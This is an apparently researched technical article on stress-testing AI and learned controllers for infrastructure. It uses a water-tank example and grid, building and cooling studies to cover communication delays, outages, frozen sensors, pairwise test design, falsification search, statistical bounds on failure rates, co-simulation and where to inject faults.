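The method guarantees only that new runs of the same kind will rarely break the constraint. It assumes noise-free data and runs that start from rest, though it can tolerate a few violations. The result also depends on filters the engineer picks beforehand. Collecting the data from a working plant would mean deliberately disturbing it, and the constraint would have to be relearned after the plant changed.

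### A frozen policy on a less predictable grid

A policy has no explicit model to compare with the plant, so testers have to change the plant and measure the result. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, published in September. Their simulated grid had 36 substations, 59 lines and one large energy store. They trained five policies, each for two million steps with exact data on customers' demand, to set the output of 10 generators and reconnect lines. They then froze the policies, which stopped further learning.

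Each trial ran for up to 3,000 five-minute steps, a little over 10 days. It ended early if the grid split, supply and demand no longer balanced, or the store became full or empty. The policies received a demand forecast, a forecast corrected by a filter using noisy measurements, or the true demand. In the stress test, demand deviated from the forecast 1.4 times as much as in training. The fall in return (the total reward over a trial) is measured on the five demand patterns used in both tests.

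| Demand data given to the policy | Trials completed, normal variation | Trials completed, stronger variation | Fall in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 25 of 25 | 45 of 50 | Just under 10% |
| Corrected forecast | 25 of 25 | 48 of 50 | About 5% |
| True demand | 25 of 25 | 49 of 50 | About 5% |

Wrong data cannot explain the 5% loss with true demand. Some of that loss may come from conditions absent from training, and some from a grid that was harder to run. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to train another set of policies under the stronger variation. The loss was almost twice as large with the forecast, so bad data and unfamiliar conditions together did more damage than unfamiliar conditions alone.

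All 75 trials in the normal test reached the end, so that test did not reveal the early failures. The 50 stressed trials in each row are not independent, because the five policies shared 10 demand patterns. The corrected forecast gave a higher average return across the policies than the raw forecast in nine of those 10 patterns.

Hu and colleagues changed only the size of the demand variation. They did not alter the lines or generators or interrupt any measurements, and they did not model voltage. The obvious next test for a policy meant for a real grid would repeat the stress test with a line's capacity reduced or a generator delivering less power than commanded.

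### Three remedies and what they cost

Developers can train on many versions of the plant, so that no single version's errors dominate. In Raisch and colleagues' study, most of the methods started from a general model trained on 450 simulated buildings. During the first year, versions of this model updated monthly had typical errors of about 0.09 °C, compared with 0.58 °C for a model trained from scratch on each house. The general model also performed well with new occupants. It did worse after houses received thick insulation, probably because well-insulated buildings were at the edge of its training range.

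Variety also reduces performance on the owner's actual plant. If the tank's pump delivers exactly its command, a gain of 1 returns the level to target in one step. With a replacement pump that delivers twice its command, the same gain makes the level swing above and below the target indefinitely. If one gain must serve every pump between these two, two-thirds has the best worst case, but it leaves a third of the deviation after each step with the ordinary pump.

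Robust design instead keeps a margin for the largest error that engineers consider plausible. For the morning peak, allowing for a pump that is 10% weak means starting with 0.80 m of water rather than 0.50 m. The margin works from the first minute and needs no new data. However, the owner forgoes some savings every day, and the margin fails if the pump loses 20%, because the level then falls by 1.1 m during the peak.

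Dennstädt adds a second controller, called a funnel controller, that uses no model, so the system depends less on having a good one. The funnel controller keeps the error inside a chosen band by correcting harder as the error nears the edge. Used alone, it can issue very large commands, amplifies measurement noise and needs frequent readings. Combining it with MPC is meant to limit these drawbacks. The need for frequent readings would still be a problem for an AI controller that acts every five minutes, so the funnel controller would fit better in the local equipment.

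Online relearning updates the model as the plant changes. Raisch and colleagues tested it on 40 simulated houses over seven years, with retrofits and changes of occupant at random times. Without updates, the average error in predicting indoor temperature an hour ahead was 0.163 °C. The best method cut this to 0.106 °C by updating the model every two months with both new data and data from the same season a year earlier. No controller used the models, so the effect on comfort or energy bills is unknown.

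Relearning always lags behind changes in the plant. In the houses, errors jumped after a change and stayed high until enough new data had arrived. Methods that kept all the old data mixed data from before and after the change, and took longer to train at each update. Relearning that takes weeks is acceptable for slow fouling, but useless when a power line has just disconnected or a pump fails during the peak.

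Smooth operation also provides little information for relearning. If a steady command of 0.222 m keeps the tank on target, the data fit a weak pump and high demand from the town equally well. If the updated model wrongly assumes high demand, the controller reserves about 0.72 m for the morning peak, and the tank still runs dry about five minutes before the peak ends. Small deliberate changes in the command would prevent this mistake but make control slightly worse.

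Learning from faulty data is the most serious risk, and Raisch and colleagues did not test it. In the example of the level sensor that froze at 0.2 m below target, the controller commanded 0.30 m. Because the reading stays constant, a model retrained after 30 minutes would estimate that customers now draw 0.30 m per step. The controller would add its usual correction to this estimate and command 0.40 m, and the tank would overflow after 45 minutes instead of 60. If a technician replaced the sensor before the overflow, the controller would still use the false demand estimate and hold the level 0.20 m above target until the next update. It would be safer to exclude suspect readings from training, compare each new model with the old one on trusted data before letting it send commands, and keep the old one ready to restore.

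## Which conditions should be tested, and how much testing is enough?

A tester who varies one condition at a time could pass the tank's controller on two faults that together make the tank overflow. At a gain of 0.5, the level settles even if every reading is 10 minutes old. With fresh readings, the level also settles if the pump and drain move 30% more water than the controller commands, though about 9 cm above target. If both faults happen at once, every correction is 30% larger than intended, so the effective gain is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is above the limit of 0.618 for readings 10 minutes old.

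If the level starts 0.40 m above target, it falls to 0.27 m below, then climbs to 0.49 m above. Each swing lasts about 49 minutes and is about 15% larger than the one before. The tank overflows after 5 hours and 40 minutes. In a two-hour test, the level would never rise more than 0.54 m above target, and a tester who looked only for an overflow would record a pass.

The same arithmetic gives the strongest pump the loop can tolerate at each age of data. The pump can deliver up to 200% of its command with 5-minute-old readings and 124% with 10-minute-old readings. With 15-minute-old readings, the level settles only if the pump delivers less than 89% of its command. A tank with a worn pump that delivers only 80% of its command would therefore pass a test with 15-minute-old readings, but its level would oscillate at the same delay after a technician fitted a new pump.

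Delays add up too. If readings are 5 minutes old and the pump acts 5 minutes late, the limit for 10-minute-old readings applies.

### A matrix for the tank

Testers have no standard list of combinations to follow, and Alves Neto counts standardised benchmarks among the open problems for learned control with delays. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, groups its stress tests by the physical mechanism that changes, such as customer demand, line capacity, data-centre cooling or backup generation. A failure in one group therefore suggests where to look for the cause.

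The matrix below applies that principle to the tank.

| Factor | Levels to test |
|---|---|
| Outage length | None; 25 minutes; 65 minutes; 12 hours |
| Age of the readings that arrive | Fresh; 5 minutes; 10 minutes; varying from 0 to 10 minutes |
| Status of the reading | Correct; frozen but unmarked; frozen and flagged as bad; correct but flagged as bad |
| Water delivered by the pump | 90%, 100%, 110% or 130% of the command |
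| Plant state when the fault begins | On target with steady demand; on target as demand falls to 0.15 m per step; 0.40 m above target; 0.95 m above empty just before the morning peak |
| Direction of loss | Measurements; commands; both |

The outage lengths roughly match the range in NERC's records. A sensor or gateway flags a reading to warn that it may be wrong. Testers should include a correct reading that has been flagged, because a controller that shuts down at every false warning is also a problem.

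The matrix leaves out readings that are 15 minutes old because the ordinary tank fails with them even when nothing else is wrong. Including them would make many runs fail for a known reason, which could hide other faults. The matrix does include a 12-hour outage because it tests the whole system, including the alarms and the fallback controller. The system should detect the outage and switch to the fallback in time.

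### When the link comes back

The end of an outage needs its own test because queued messages can all arrive at once. Suppose the tank's measurements have been waiting in a gateway for an hour. If the controller reads one message per step, oldest first, it never catches up. It keeps using readings that are an hour old, four times the age that made the tank overflow in the earlier example.

Queued commands can do more immediate damage. Suppose the level is 0.40 m below target when the link to the pump fails, and the pump keeps delivering its normal 0.20 m per step. The controller calls for 0.40 m per step. If it sends this as a setting, 12 queued copies arriving together are harmless, because each replaces the last with the same number. But if it sends an instruction to add 0.20 m per step, the 12 copies add up to an extra 2.40 m per step, and a pump that couldn't deliver that much would run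 at its maximum.

A tester should hold messages back and release them together, as well as discard them. The tester should also deliver some out of order, then watch the plant for at least two full swings. If the controller uses integral action, the tester should also check its accumulated error, because an hour of uncorrected error may still be driving the pump after the level has returned to target.

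### How few runs can cover the matrix?

Apart from the direction of loss, the matrix has five factors with four levels each, or 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them in each of the three directions would take 3,072 runs.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs than testing every combination of all the factors. A pairwise set includes every combination of levels for every two factors at least once. Two factors with four levels each have 16 combinations, so the set needs at least 16 runs. Five such factors form 10 pairs, which gives 160 combinations to cover. Each run covers 10 of them, and 16 well-chosen runs cover each combination exactly once. Repeating the set for each of the three directions of loss takes 48 runs.

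The case for testing small combinations of conditions comes mostly from software and other engineered systems. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) notes that interactions among a small number of components cause most faults. According to earlier work cited in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), software failures typically involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. These findings are weaker evidence for a control loop, where small errors in several places can add up to a large one. Even in software, they do not rule out failures that involve three, four or five parameters.

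The tank could have a three-way failure during the morning peak, when demand is 0.35 m per step for 10 steps and the maximum command is 0.30 m. Suppose the controller delivers the normal 0.20 m until a reading shows that the peak has begun, then switches to the maximum. The switch takes one step with fresh readings and three steps with readings that are 10 minutes old.

- A sound pump and old readings lower the level by 0.80 m.
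- A pump delivering 90% and fresh readings lower it by 0.87 m.
- A pump delivering 90% and old readings lower it by 1.01 m.

If the tank holds 0.95 m of water when the peak starts, it runs dry only in the last case. If it starts at the target of 2.0 m, it does not run dry in any of the three. The failure therefore occurs only when a low start, a weak pump and old readings are combined. A 16-run set includes the low start and the weak pump together only once, and the tank passes that run if the readings are fresh or 5 minutes old. A set of 16 runs can cover at most 16 of the 64 combinations of settings for any three factors.

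One fault can also keep another from being tested. Only one of the 16 runs combines 10-minute-old readings with a pump delivering 130%. If the reading in that run is also frozen, its age makes no difference and the growing swing never appears, yet the run still counts as covering the pair. Testers can reduce this risk by starting the faults at different times, so that the delay and the strong pump act for several hours before the reading freezes. They can also assign the levels differently in each of the three sets of 16, which covers up to 48 of the 64 three-way combinations without adding runs.

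Some combinations cannot occur, for example if the protocol has no way to flag a reading. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* notes that testers often handle these cases by adjusting a test set that was designed without accounting for them. Deleting a run to remove one impossible pair would also remove the other nine pairs in that run, so the tester has to cover those pairs in other runs.

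After a run fails, a tester can find out which conditions caused the failure by repeating the run several times, returning one factor to normal each time. If the tank survives with fresh readings and a faulty pump, and again with stale readings and a sound pump, the failure needs both faults.

### What counts as a pass?

Testers should choose the severity of the faults and the pass marks before they see the results. When Hu and colleagues made demand on their simulated grid less predictable, they set the severity on a separate group of cases, using only the true demand, before they looked at how the policies performed with forecasts.

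The basic requirement is that no limit is crossed. For the tank, the level must stay between empty and the brim, and the commands must stay within the pump's range. The commands need testing because a learned controller may contain nothing that limits them. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 31 conventional and 31 AI-based controllers built in Simulink, a widely used engineering design program. Blocks that enforce constraints, such as one that caps a command, largely disappeared from the AI-based designs, although practitioners expected to find them. The models came from open repositories and research benchmarks, so the proportions may differ in working plants.

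Time survived is a useful measure when a fault is severe enough that some failure is likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports a test in which a transmission line suddenly went out of service on a small simulated grid. Over 20 runs, a plain learned policy lasted about 50 steps on average. Adding a shield, which blocks commands it predicts will be unsafe, raised the average to 158 steps. A controller with two levels of decision-making and a shield lasted all 200 steps.

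The simpler policy and the two-level controller differed in more than survival time. The shield blocked the simpler policy's commands about 24 times per run, compared with once every four runs for the two-level controller. Peak line load under the simpler policy also averaged 114% of capacity. Testers should therefore record how often a protective layer intervenes, because a controller that needs constant correction has little protection if that layer fails.

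A fault must be detected early enough for someone to respond before it causes harm. If the frozen reading in the earlier example makes the tank overflow after 60 minutes, and someone needs 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, the alarm must sound within 40 minutes. Of the two frozen-value alarms worked out earlier, the one triggered by six identical readings meets this limit, but the one triggered by 10 does not.

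Recovery time should be defined so that an oscillating level does not count as recovered when it merely passes through the target, which it does twice in every cycle. For the tank, recovery could mean that the level comes within 0.10 m of target after the fault ends and stays there for an hour. The tester should measure from the moment the link returns, because the queued messages may cause a second disturbance.

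Testers should also compare the AI controller with its fallback by running both through the same faults, with the same demand and starting level. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) scores an AI agent for managing congested power lines as a percentage of its own undisturbed performance. This measures how much performance the agent loses, but an operator also needs to know whether the simpler controller would have done better. An AI controller that loses a third of its savings during a fault may still beat the fallback, while one that loses a tenth may not if its advantage was small to begin with. Operators could sensibly hand over control at the point where the fallback does better.

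### Scoring a run by its smallest margin

A pass or a fail says nothing about how close the controller came to the limit. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a precise way to write requirements about quantities that change over time, and it also gives each run a score. For the tank, one requirement is

G[0, 12 h] (level < 1.0 m above target)

G means "at every moment in this period". The score is the smallest value of 1.0 minus the level during those 12 hours. A run that peaks at 0.40 m scores 0.60, and a run that overflows scores below zero. If there are two requirements and both must hold, the score is the smaller of the two. A requirement that something happens at some point in a period uses F, for "eventually", and takes the largest margin instead. The recovery rule above becomes

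F[0, 30 min] G[0, 60 min] (distance from target < 0.10 m)

if the tank has half an hour to start its steady hour.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 within that time scores about 0.4, even if the car exceeds 120 a second after the period ends. A run that reaches 120.2 within the period scores about −0.2. *RampoNN* (2025) uses a similar requirement for a simulated water tank under a programmable controller, whose water level must not exceed 8 during a 30-second period.

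Once each run has a score, software can look for failures by searching for the conditions that give the lowest score. It picks a set of conditions, simulates the run, calculates the score and uses it to choose the next set. For the tank, those conditions could be the pump's delivery, the age of the readings, the start and length of the outage, and the demand in each hour. Engineers call this falsification, because the aim is to show that the requirement is false.

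A score can guide the search only if it changes. The table below shows the tank when readings are 10 minutes old and the level starts 0.40 m above target. The second requirement is that the level stays less than 0.40 m above target between 30 and 90 minutes after the start.

| Water delivered by the pump | Score for no overflow in 12 hours | Score for the second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of command | 0.60 | 0.175 |
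| 110% | 0.60 | 0.095 |
| 120% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 130% | Below zero (overflows) | −0.085 |

The overflow score does not show the failure approaching as the pump gets stronger, because the worst moment in each of the first three runs is at the start. The second score falls steadily, so it would guide the search towards the failure. It also needs only 90 minutes of simulated time instead of 12 hours.

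*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes the same difficulty with searches that use a policy's reward. A well-trained policy earns a high reward in nearly every run. In a standard pole-balancing task, all successful runs earn the same reward, so the reward can't guide the search. Lin and colleagues instead test the hardest conditions first. They spread the remaining tests widely because a policy may pass a hard case and fail an easier one, as happens with the tank when a new pump replaces a worn one. Their method needed less than half as much testing as random tests did.

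Differences in units can also distort a search. If the level requirement is in metres and the flow requirement is in litres per minute, the smallest margin may nearly always come from the level because its numbers are smaller. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool designed to avoid this problem. A simpler remedy for the tank is to divide each margin by the range the plant allows for that quantity.

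### How many failures do searches find?

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test simulated control systems. Each tool has 10 attempts at each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run.

According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a tool called FReaK found a failure in the condenser in all 10 of its attempts in the 2025 competition, after about 45 simulations on average. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system and calculates which input would give the lowest score. It did not take part in 2026, when neither random testing nor any tool with a reported result found a failure. The 2026 results on their own therefore make the controller look safer than it is.

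One 2026 tool also estimated the share of possible inputs that would make the condenser fail. Its 95% upper bound was zero at the reported precision, under the same broad input rules that FReaK had used. Those rules let competitors choose the shape of their inputs, so the two tools may not have searched the same set. Even so, operators should be cautious about a statistical guarantee that depends on how the tester described the inputs.

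A second benchmark uses a neural network to position a magnet in mid-air. Random testing found a failure in every attempt, after an average of 39 simulations. When the organisers allowed a slightly larger position error, random testing found no failures under the broad input rules, while FReaK still found one in every attempt, after about 31 simulations. A small change in a requirement can therefore cause random testing to miss failures that still exist.

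Knowledge of the plant can save thousands of simulations. In the car example, random testing found no failure in 10 attempts totaling 15,000 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose inputs, and the first simulation of every attempt produced a failure. The information given to the model identified one input as the throttle, and full throttle was enough to cause the failure. An engineer would probably have tried that too. The method found no failure in the steam condenser, though it had only 100 simulations per attempt. Testers should try the obvious extremes by hand before running a search.

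Other searches learn from past runs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) used a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to predict which conditions would cause failures. The method found failures in 33 of 37 benchmark problems. The benchmarks included requirements on the levels in a two-tank system.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to learned policies for parking a car, keeping a simulated humanoid upright and driving round a track. They trained a model on the step-by-step log of each policy's training. Given a new starting condition, the model predicts how the run will unfold and how likely it is to fail. The search then runs only 50 promising cases in the real simulator. The table compares the average number of new failures among those 50 with the number found using the best earlier prediction method. The last column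 is calculated from the share of logged cases that failed when Xu and colleagues ran them again.

| Task | DreamTest | Best earlier method | Expected from 50 logged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 3.3 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The search helped most where failures were rare. On the parking task, actual random tests found an average of 0.5 failures in 50 tests. On the driving task, where about one in eight logged cases failed, the search found only about twice as many failures as expected from that rate. On the humanoid task, the difference between the search and the best earlier method was not statistically significant.

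These yields are higher than the failure rates to expect in service, because a search is meant to find bad cases and picks them far more often than they occur. In the parking task, 29% of the chosen tests found a new failure, but only 1.4% of the logged cases failed when run again. A search can show that a controller has a weakness, but a separate random sample is needed to estimate how often that weakness will matter.

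Xu's and Lin's teams also both defined a test by its starting conditions, such as the position of the car or the shape of the track, and changed nothing once the policy began to act, so none of their tests cut a link or froze a reading during a run. A tester could apply the same methods to an infrastructure controller by adding the time, length and kind of fault to the test description, but could not predict from the two teams' yields how many failures this would find.

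### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose a tester draws 300 faults at random from a realistic range and the tank survives them all. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* of about 3/300, or 1%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains this shortcut, known as the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent runs without a failure. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 14% for the two-level grid controller, which completed 20 runs without a failure.

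Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the fault occurs. The tank's unreliable network had about 525 outages a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about five overflows a year. To support a claim of less than one overflow in 10 years, the tester would need to show a failure rate below one in 5,250, which takes about 15,750 runs without an overflow. A fast simulator could complete that many runs, but a test rig that runs in real time could not.

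The runs also have to be independent. Hu and colleagues' policies completed all 25 runs in the normal test with each kind of demand data. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11%, but they came from five policies facing the same five demand patterns. If the demand pattern alone determines whether a policy fails, there are only five independent trials, and the bound rises to 45%. Cutting one long run into 300 pieces would not produce 300 independent trials either, because the pieces share the same pump, weather and starting level.

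The bound applies only to the range of conditions the tester sampled. If the outages came from a site record whose longest entry is 64 minutes, 300 clean runs provide no evidence about an eight-hour outage. If the test drops each message independently, the result is weak evidence about the clustered losses of a real network. The rule also does not apply to the 48 pairwise runs, because the tester chose them to cover combinations rather than drawing them at random.

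One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault and rerunning that one case is not enough, because the repair may have changed the controller's behaviour elsewhere, so the other 299 runs no longer count as clean. Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect during training. When they repeated logged driving cases with the final policy, 227 of the old failures passed, but 291 cases that had passed earlier now failed. After retraining, the count of clean runs has to restart from zero, preferably with newly drawn faults as well as the old failures.

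## How are degraded conditions reproduced safely?

Testers begin with a simulated tank, where an overflow does no damage, and replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the method, gives a typical order for learned controllers: simulation and replayed data, then shadow operation beside the existing controller, then a small live trial. The controller enters full use only after the operator has tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old controller. Many plans, including the one for data-centre cooling in *LC-Opt*, add tests on real hardware before shadow operation.

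### Simulating the plant

A plant simulation calculates how the equipment would respond to each command. It can run a 12-hour outage in seconds and repeat it exactly. It also shows the tester both the sensor reading and the true value, which no real plant can do.

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) separates wrong decisions from harmful ones in a simulation of 20 building zones over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a simple rule increased the ventilation if the measured carbon dioxide had reached 1,000 parts per million. Saad Saoud made the sensors drift and lose readings, then compared the results with those of the same rule acting on the true concentration, under identical weather and occupancy. The two runs disagreed on 2.6% of decisions with ordinary drift. With eight times as much drift, the figure rose to 7.0%, but air quality,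 energy use and comfort barely changed.

Smoothing the readings by taking the median of the last three made the decisions worse. It raised the disagreement at ordinary drift to 6.3%, probably because a median of readings taken 15 minutes apart is slow to follow a change. The building was invented, and the controller was not a learned one. The outcomes were averaged over the whole month, which could hide a single hour in which a tank overflows.

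A plant simulation alone leaves out the control system's messages. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) imposes pump outages directly on two standard water-network models. This method can show how the outages affect the water, but not whether a controller would detect that its commands had stopped working.

A controller is ready for the next stage when it passes the cases and limits chosen in the previous section. The simulator must also reproduce plant records that its builders did not use to fit it.

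### What if the simulator shares the controller's mistakes?

A simulator that copies the controller's model cannot reveal mismatch between that model and the plant. In the earlier example, the controller's model treats a worn pump as sound. The simulated pump would be sound too, so the controller's predictions would match the simulation however many times the tester ran it. The same problem arises when one simulator is used to both train and test a policy. *LC-Opt* proposes doing this with a simulation that its developers validated against the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, with later tests on a small physical cooling system.

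One remedy is to have a separate team build the test model from pump curves and pipe sizes rather than operating data. This removes errors specific to the first model, but two teams working from the same drawings may both leave out the same side chamber.

Testers can also perturb the simulator's parameters, for example by varying the pump's delivery from 90% to 130%. This takes little work and needs no second team, but it produces only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Scaling the pump's delivery, for instance, cannot make the pump act one step late.

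Held-out plant data seem more convincing, because the real plant does not share the model's assumptions. They can still mislead if a controller was running during the recording. With the tank's usual rule and a deviation of *x*, the records contain

inflow = 0.20 − 0.5*x*

next deviation = 0.5*x*

Combining these gives

next deviation = 0.20 − inflow

This equation fits every record perfectly, including the held-out ones. It also predicts that pumping in an extra 0.10 m will lower the level by 0.10 m. The records show high inflow followed by a low level because the controller pumps harder when the level is low.

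*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a simulator for hotel cooling. The simulator predicted each unit's response by looking up similar moments in the building's records. Because the old controller opened the valves when rooms were hot, the simulator learned to associate open valves with hot rooms for some units. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use also fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team eventually abandoned the simulator.

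The most useful records for catching such errors are those in which someone changed the command for reasons unrelated to the level, such as records of commissioning trials. Even these records cover only the conditions the plant was in at the time.

### Joining the plant to a network

In a joint simulation, one program simulates the plant, another simulates the network, and a third coordinates them. Aziz, Og and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids*, linked a power-flow simulator called OpenDSS to a network simulator called ns-3. In one of their scenarios, a controller adjusts the voltage at a transformer. Each cycle works as follows:

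1. The grid simulator calculates the voltages, and a simulated sensor produces a time-stamped reading.
2. The coordinating program passes the reading to the network simulator, which creates a packet at the sensor's location.
3. The network simulator moves the packet from link to link, adding delays and occasionally losing it.
4. If the packet arrives, the controller uses the reading to decide whether to raise the voltage, lower it or leave it alone.
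5. The command crosses the simulated network in the same way, and the grid simulator applies it and recalculates the voltages.

The simulators must stay synchronized. If the grid simulator has already calculated up to 10:06, it cannot properly apply a command that arrives at 10:05. The simplest solution is lock-step, in which all the programs advance by the same small step and then exchange data, even if nothing has happened. In a faster method, each program reports the time of its next event, and a coordinator advances them all to the earliest one. Aziz and colleagues simulated 40 seconds of grid operation in over 9 seconds with lock-step and less than 2 seconds with the faster method.

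Both methods are conservative, which means they always run events in time order. *Smart Grids Co-Simulations* (2021) also describes an optimistic approach, which detects timing errors during the run and reverses them. With any of these methods, testers need a rule for simultaneous events. If a reading and a command occur at the same instant, Aziz and colleagues take the reading first and apply the command in the next step.

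Joint simulation can reveal problems that neither simulator would show alone. *Towards an Efficient Simulation Approach for Transmission Systems with ICT Infrastructures* (Sabot, Labeau and colleagues, 2023) simulated the loss of a generator on a 39-bus grid, after which a control centre sent messages to reduce customers' demand. On slow links already busy with routine measurements, the extra messages changed communication delays by up to 7.5 milliseconds. On links twice as fast, the change was 0.01 milliseconds. These delays are short, but they show that messages sent in an emergency can cause congestion that a test with only routine traffic would miss.

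The effect of a delay can be hard to see. In *High-Fidelity Digital Twin Dataset Generation for Inverter-Based Microgrids Under Multi-Scenario Disturbances* (2026), a communication delay slightly changed the slope of the frequency curve but caused no sharp jump. In *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026), failed links between batteries had little effect, while a half-second delay caused small oscillations and slower settling. Testers should therefore compare each faulty run with a run that is identical except for the fault.

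### When the simulated clock causes the fault

Timing errors in a joint simulation can make a sound controller fail a test or a faulty one pass. *Smart Grid Co-Simulation with MOSAIK and HLA* (Steinbrink, van der Meer and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations of a wind turbine whose blades turn to shed power when a gust spins it too fast. In a detailed reference simulation, the turbine reached its speed limit at 2.419 seconds. When the researchers split the turbine and its controller between two simulators, a step of 0.02 seconds reproduced the event more accurately than a step of 0.015 seconds, because the next step after 2.419 seconds fell at 2.42 seconds rather than 2.43. One of the two systems used to coordinate the simulators, as configured, also delivered every message a full step late.

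If a joint simulation runs in 5-minute steps and delays every message by one extra step, a tester who sets a 10-minute delay is testing a 15-minute one. This could change the tank's test result, because the tank settles with 10-minute-old readings and overflows with 15-minute-old ones. Rounding causes the opposite error. *Embedded Network Test-Bed for Validating Real-Time Control Algorithms* (2012) warns that a delay shorter than the simulator's fixed step does not register. A 4-minute delay would therefore have no effect in the tank's simulation, although in service it could leave the controller using the previous reading.

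Testers can check for both errors by sending one message with a known delay and recording when it arrives. They should then repeat a few runs with a step 10 times smaller. If the verdict changes, the simulation is not yet good enough to judge the controller.

### Emulated networks and recorded outages

A network simulator calculates what would happen to a message, while a network emulator carries real messages between real programs and delays, drops or reorders them. Emulation therefore also tests the communications software, which a simulation usually simplifies. In *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Power System Wide-Area Measurement-Based Control Using Open-Source Software* (2018), moving a program from a real network port to an emulated one required changing only the port's name. But the test has to run in real time, and emulating thousands of devices can take a lot of computing power. *Improvements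 in OMNeT++/INET Real-Time Scheduler for Emulation Mode* (2015) lists the software tool netem among the usual ways to impair a network link, and describes a real remote-control program that adjusted a simulated grid over an emulated network.

Testers can use an emulator to replay an outage from the site's own logs. The sending and arrival times in the logs show how long each message was delayed or whether it was lost. The emulator then applies the same sequence of delays and losses to the test messages. This preserves the clusters and sudden changes that an average removes. In the 5G delay tests described earlier, a standard learned policy lost far more reward with recorded delays than with fixed ones.

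The replay should reproduce the recorded network behavior while letting the plant respond to the controller's commands. If the tester plays back the old level readings as well, those commands can no longer affect the readings the controller receives. It also helps to move the outage to a worse time. A link failure recorded at 3:00 may have been harmless, but the same failure could be serious at 7:00, when the tank has little margin before the morning peak.

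Recorded delays also reflect the traffic at the time of recording, so they would not include the congestion that Sabot and colleagues found when a control centre sent emergency messages. A log kept at the receiving end may stop during the worst outages, so testers should compare it with one kept at the sending end.

### Where should the fault go in?

A level reading passes through several pieces of equipment and software before it reaches the policy. If a tester makes the reading 15 minutes old, the injection point (the place where the fault enters) determines which of those components the test covers.

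| Where the tester adds the delay | What the test covers | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the policy's input | The policy | Gateway, network, time-stamp check, alarms and fallback |
| At the SCADA server's output | Time-stamp check, policy, alarms and fallback | Gateway and network |
| Between the sensor and the gateway | Everything from the gateway onwards | The sensor |

Suppose the controller rejects readings more than 10 minutes old. If testers put an old value directly into the policy's input, the tank overflows, but this test is too harsh because the controller would have rejected that reading in service. If they instead delay the reading at the SCADA server and keep its original time stamp, the controller rejects it and passes the test. But if the gateway stamps each reading with its own time, the controller's check accepts old data, and only a delay between the sensor and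 the gateway exposes this fault.

Missing readings raise the same problem. The data pipeline in *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) cleans, checks and fills in sensor values before the AI controller receives them. In Ali and colleagues' system, when a reading is missing from the temperature forecaster's input, software replaces it with an estimate based on the same time on recent days. If a test deletes the reading at the sensor, the software fills the gap as it would in operation, and the system receives a plausible value that may be wrong. Deleting the reading after this step instead tests a gap that the software would normally have filled.

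*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for groups of buildings that share energy, injects failures of measurements, forecasts, commands and equipment separately. When a simulated meter fails, the building's real consumption stays the same and only the controller's information changes. The simulator also records both the command that the controller requested and the one that the equipment received. A tester needs both records to distinguish a controller that did nothing from one whose command never arrived.

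Injecting faults at the policy's input is quick and shows how much safety depends on the surrounding checks, but it cannot replace a test of the whole path.

### Real controllers with simulated water

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the tank's real gateway and local pump controller sit on a bench, wired to a computer that simulates the water. The computer produces the signal that a level sensor would send, reads the command to the pump and updates the level in real time. The tester can unplug a cable or restart the gateway and see what the devices do. Earlier stages have to assume what the pump does when messages stop, but a bench test can show whether it holds its last command.

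The main drawback of bench testing is the time it takes. Of the 48 pairwise runs in the tank's matrix, 12 include a 12-hour outage, and those outages alone would occupy the bench for six days. Testers therefore usually move only the most informative cases from simulation to the bench.

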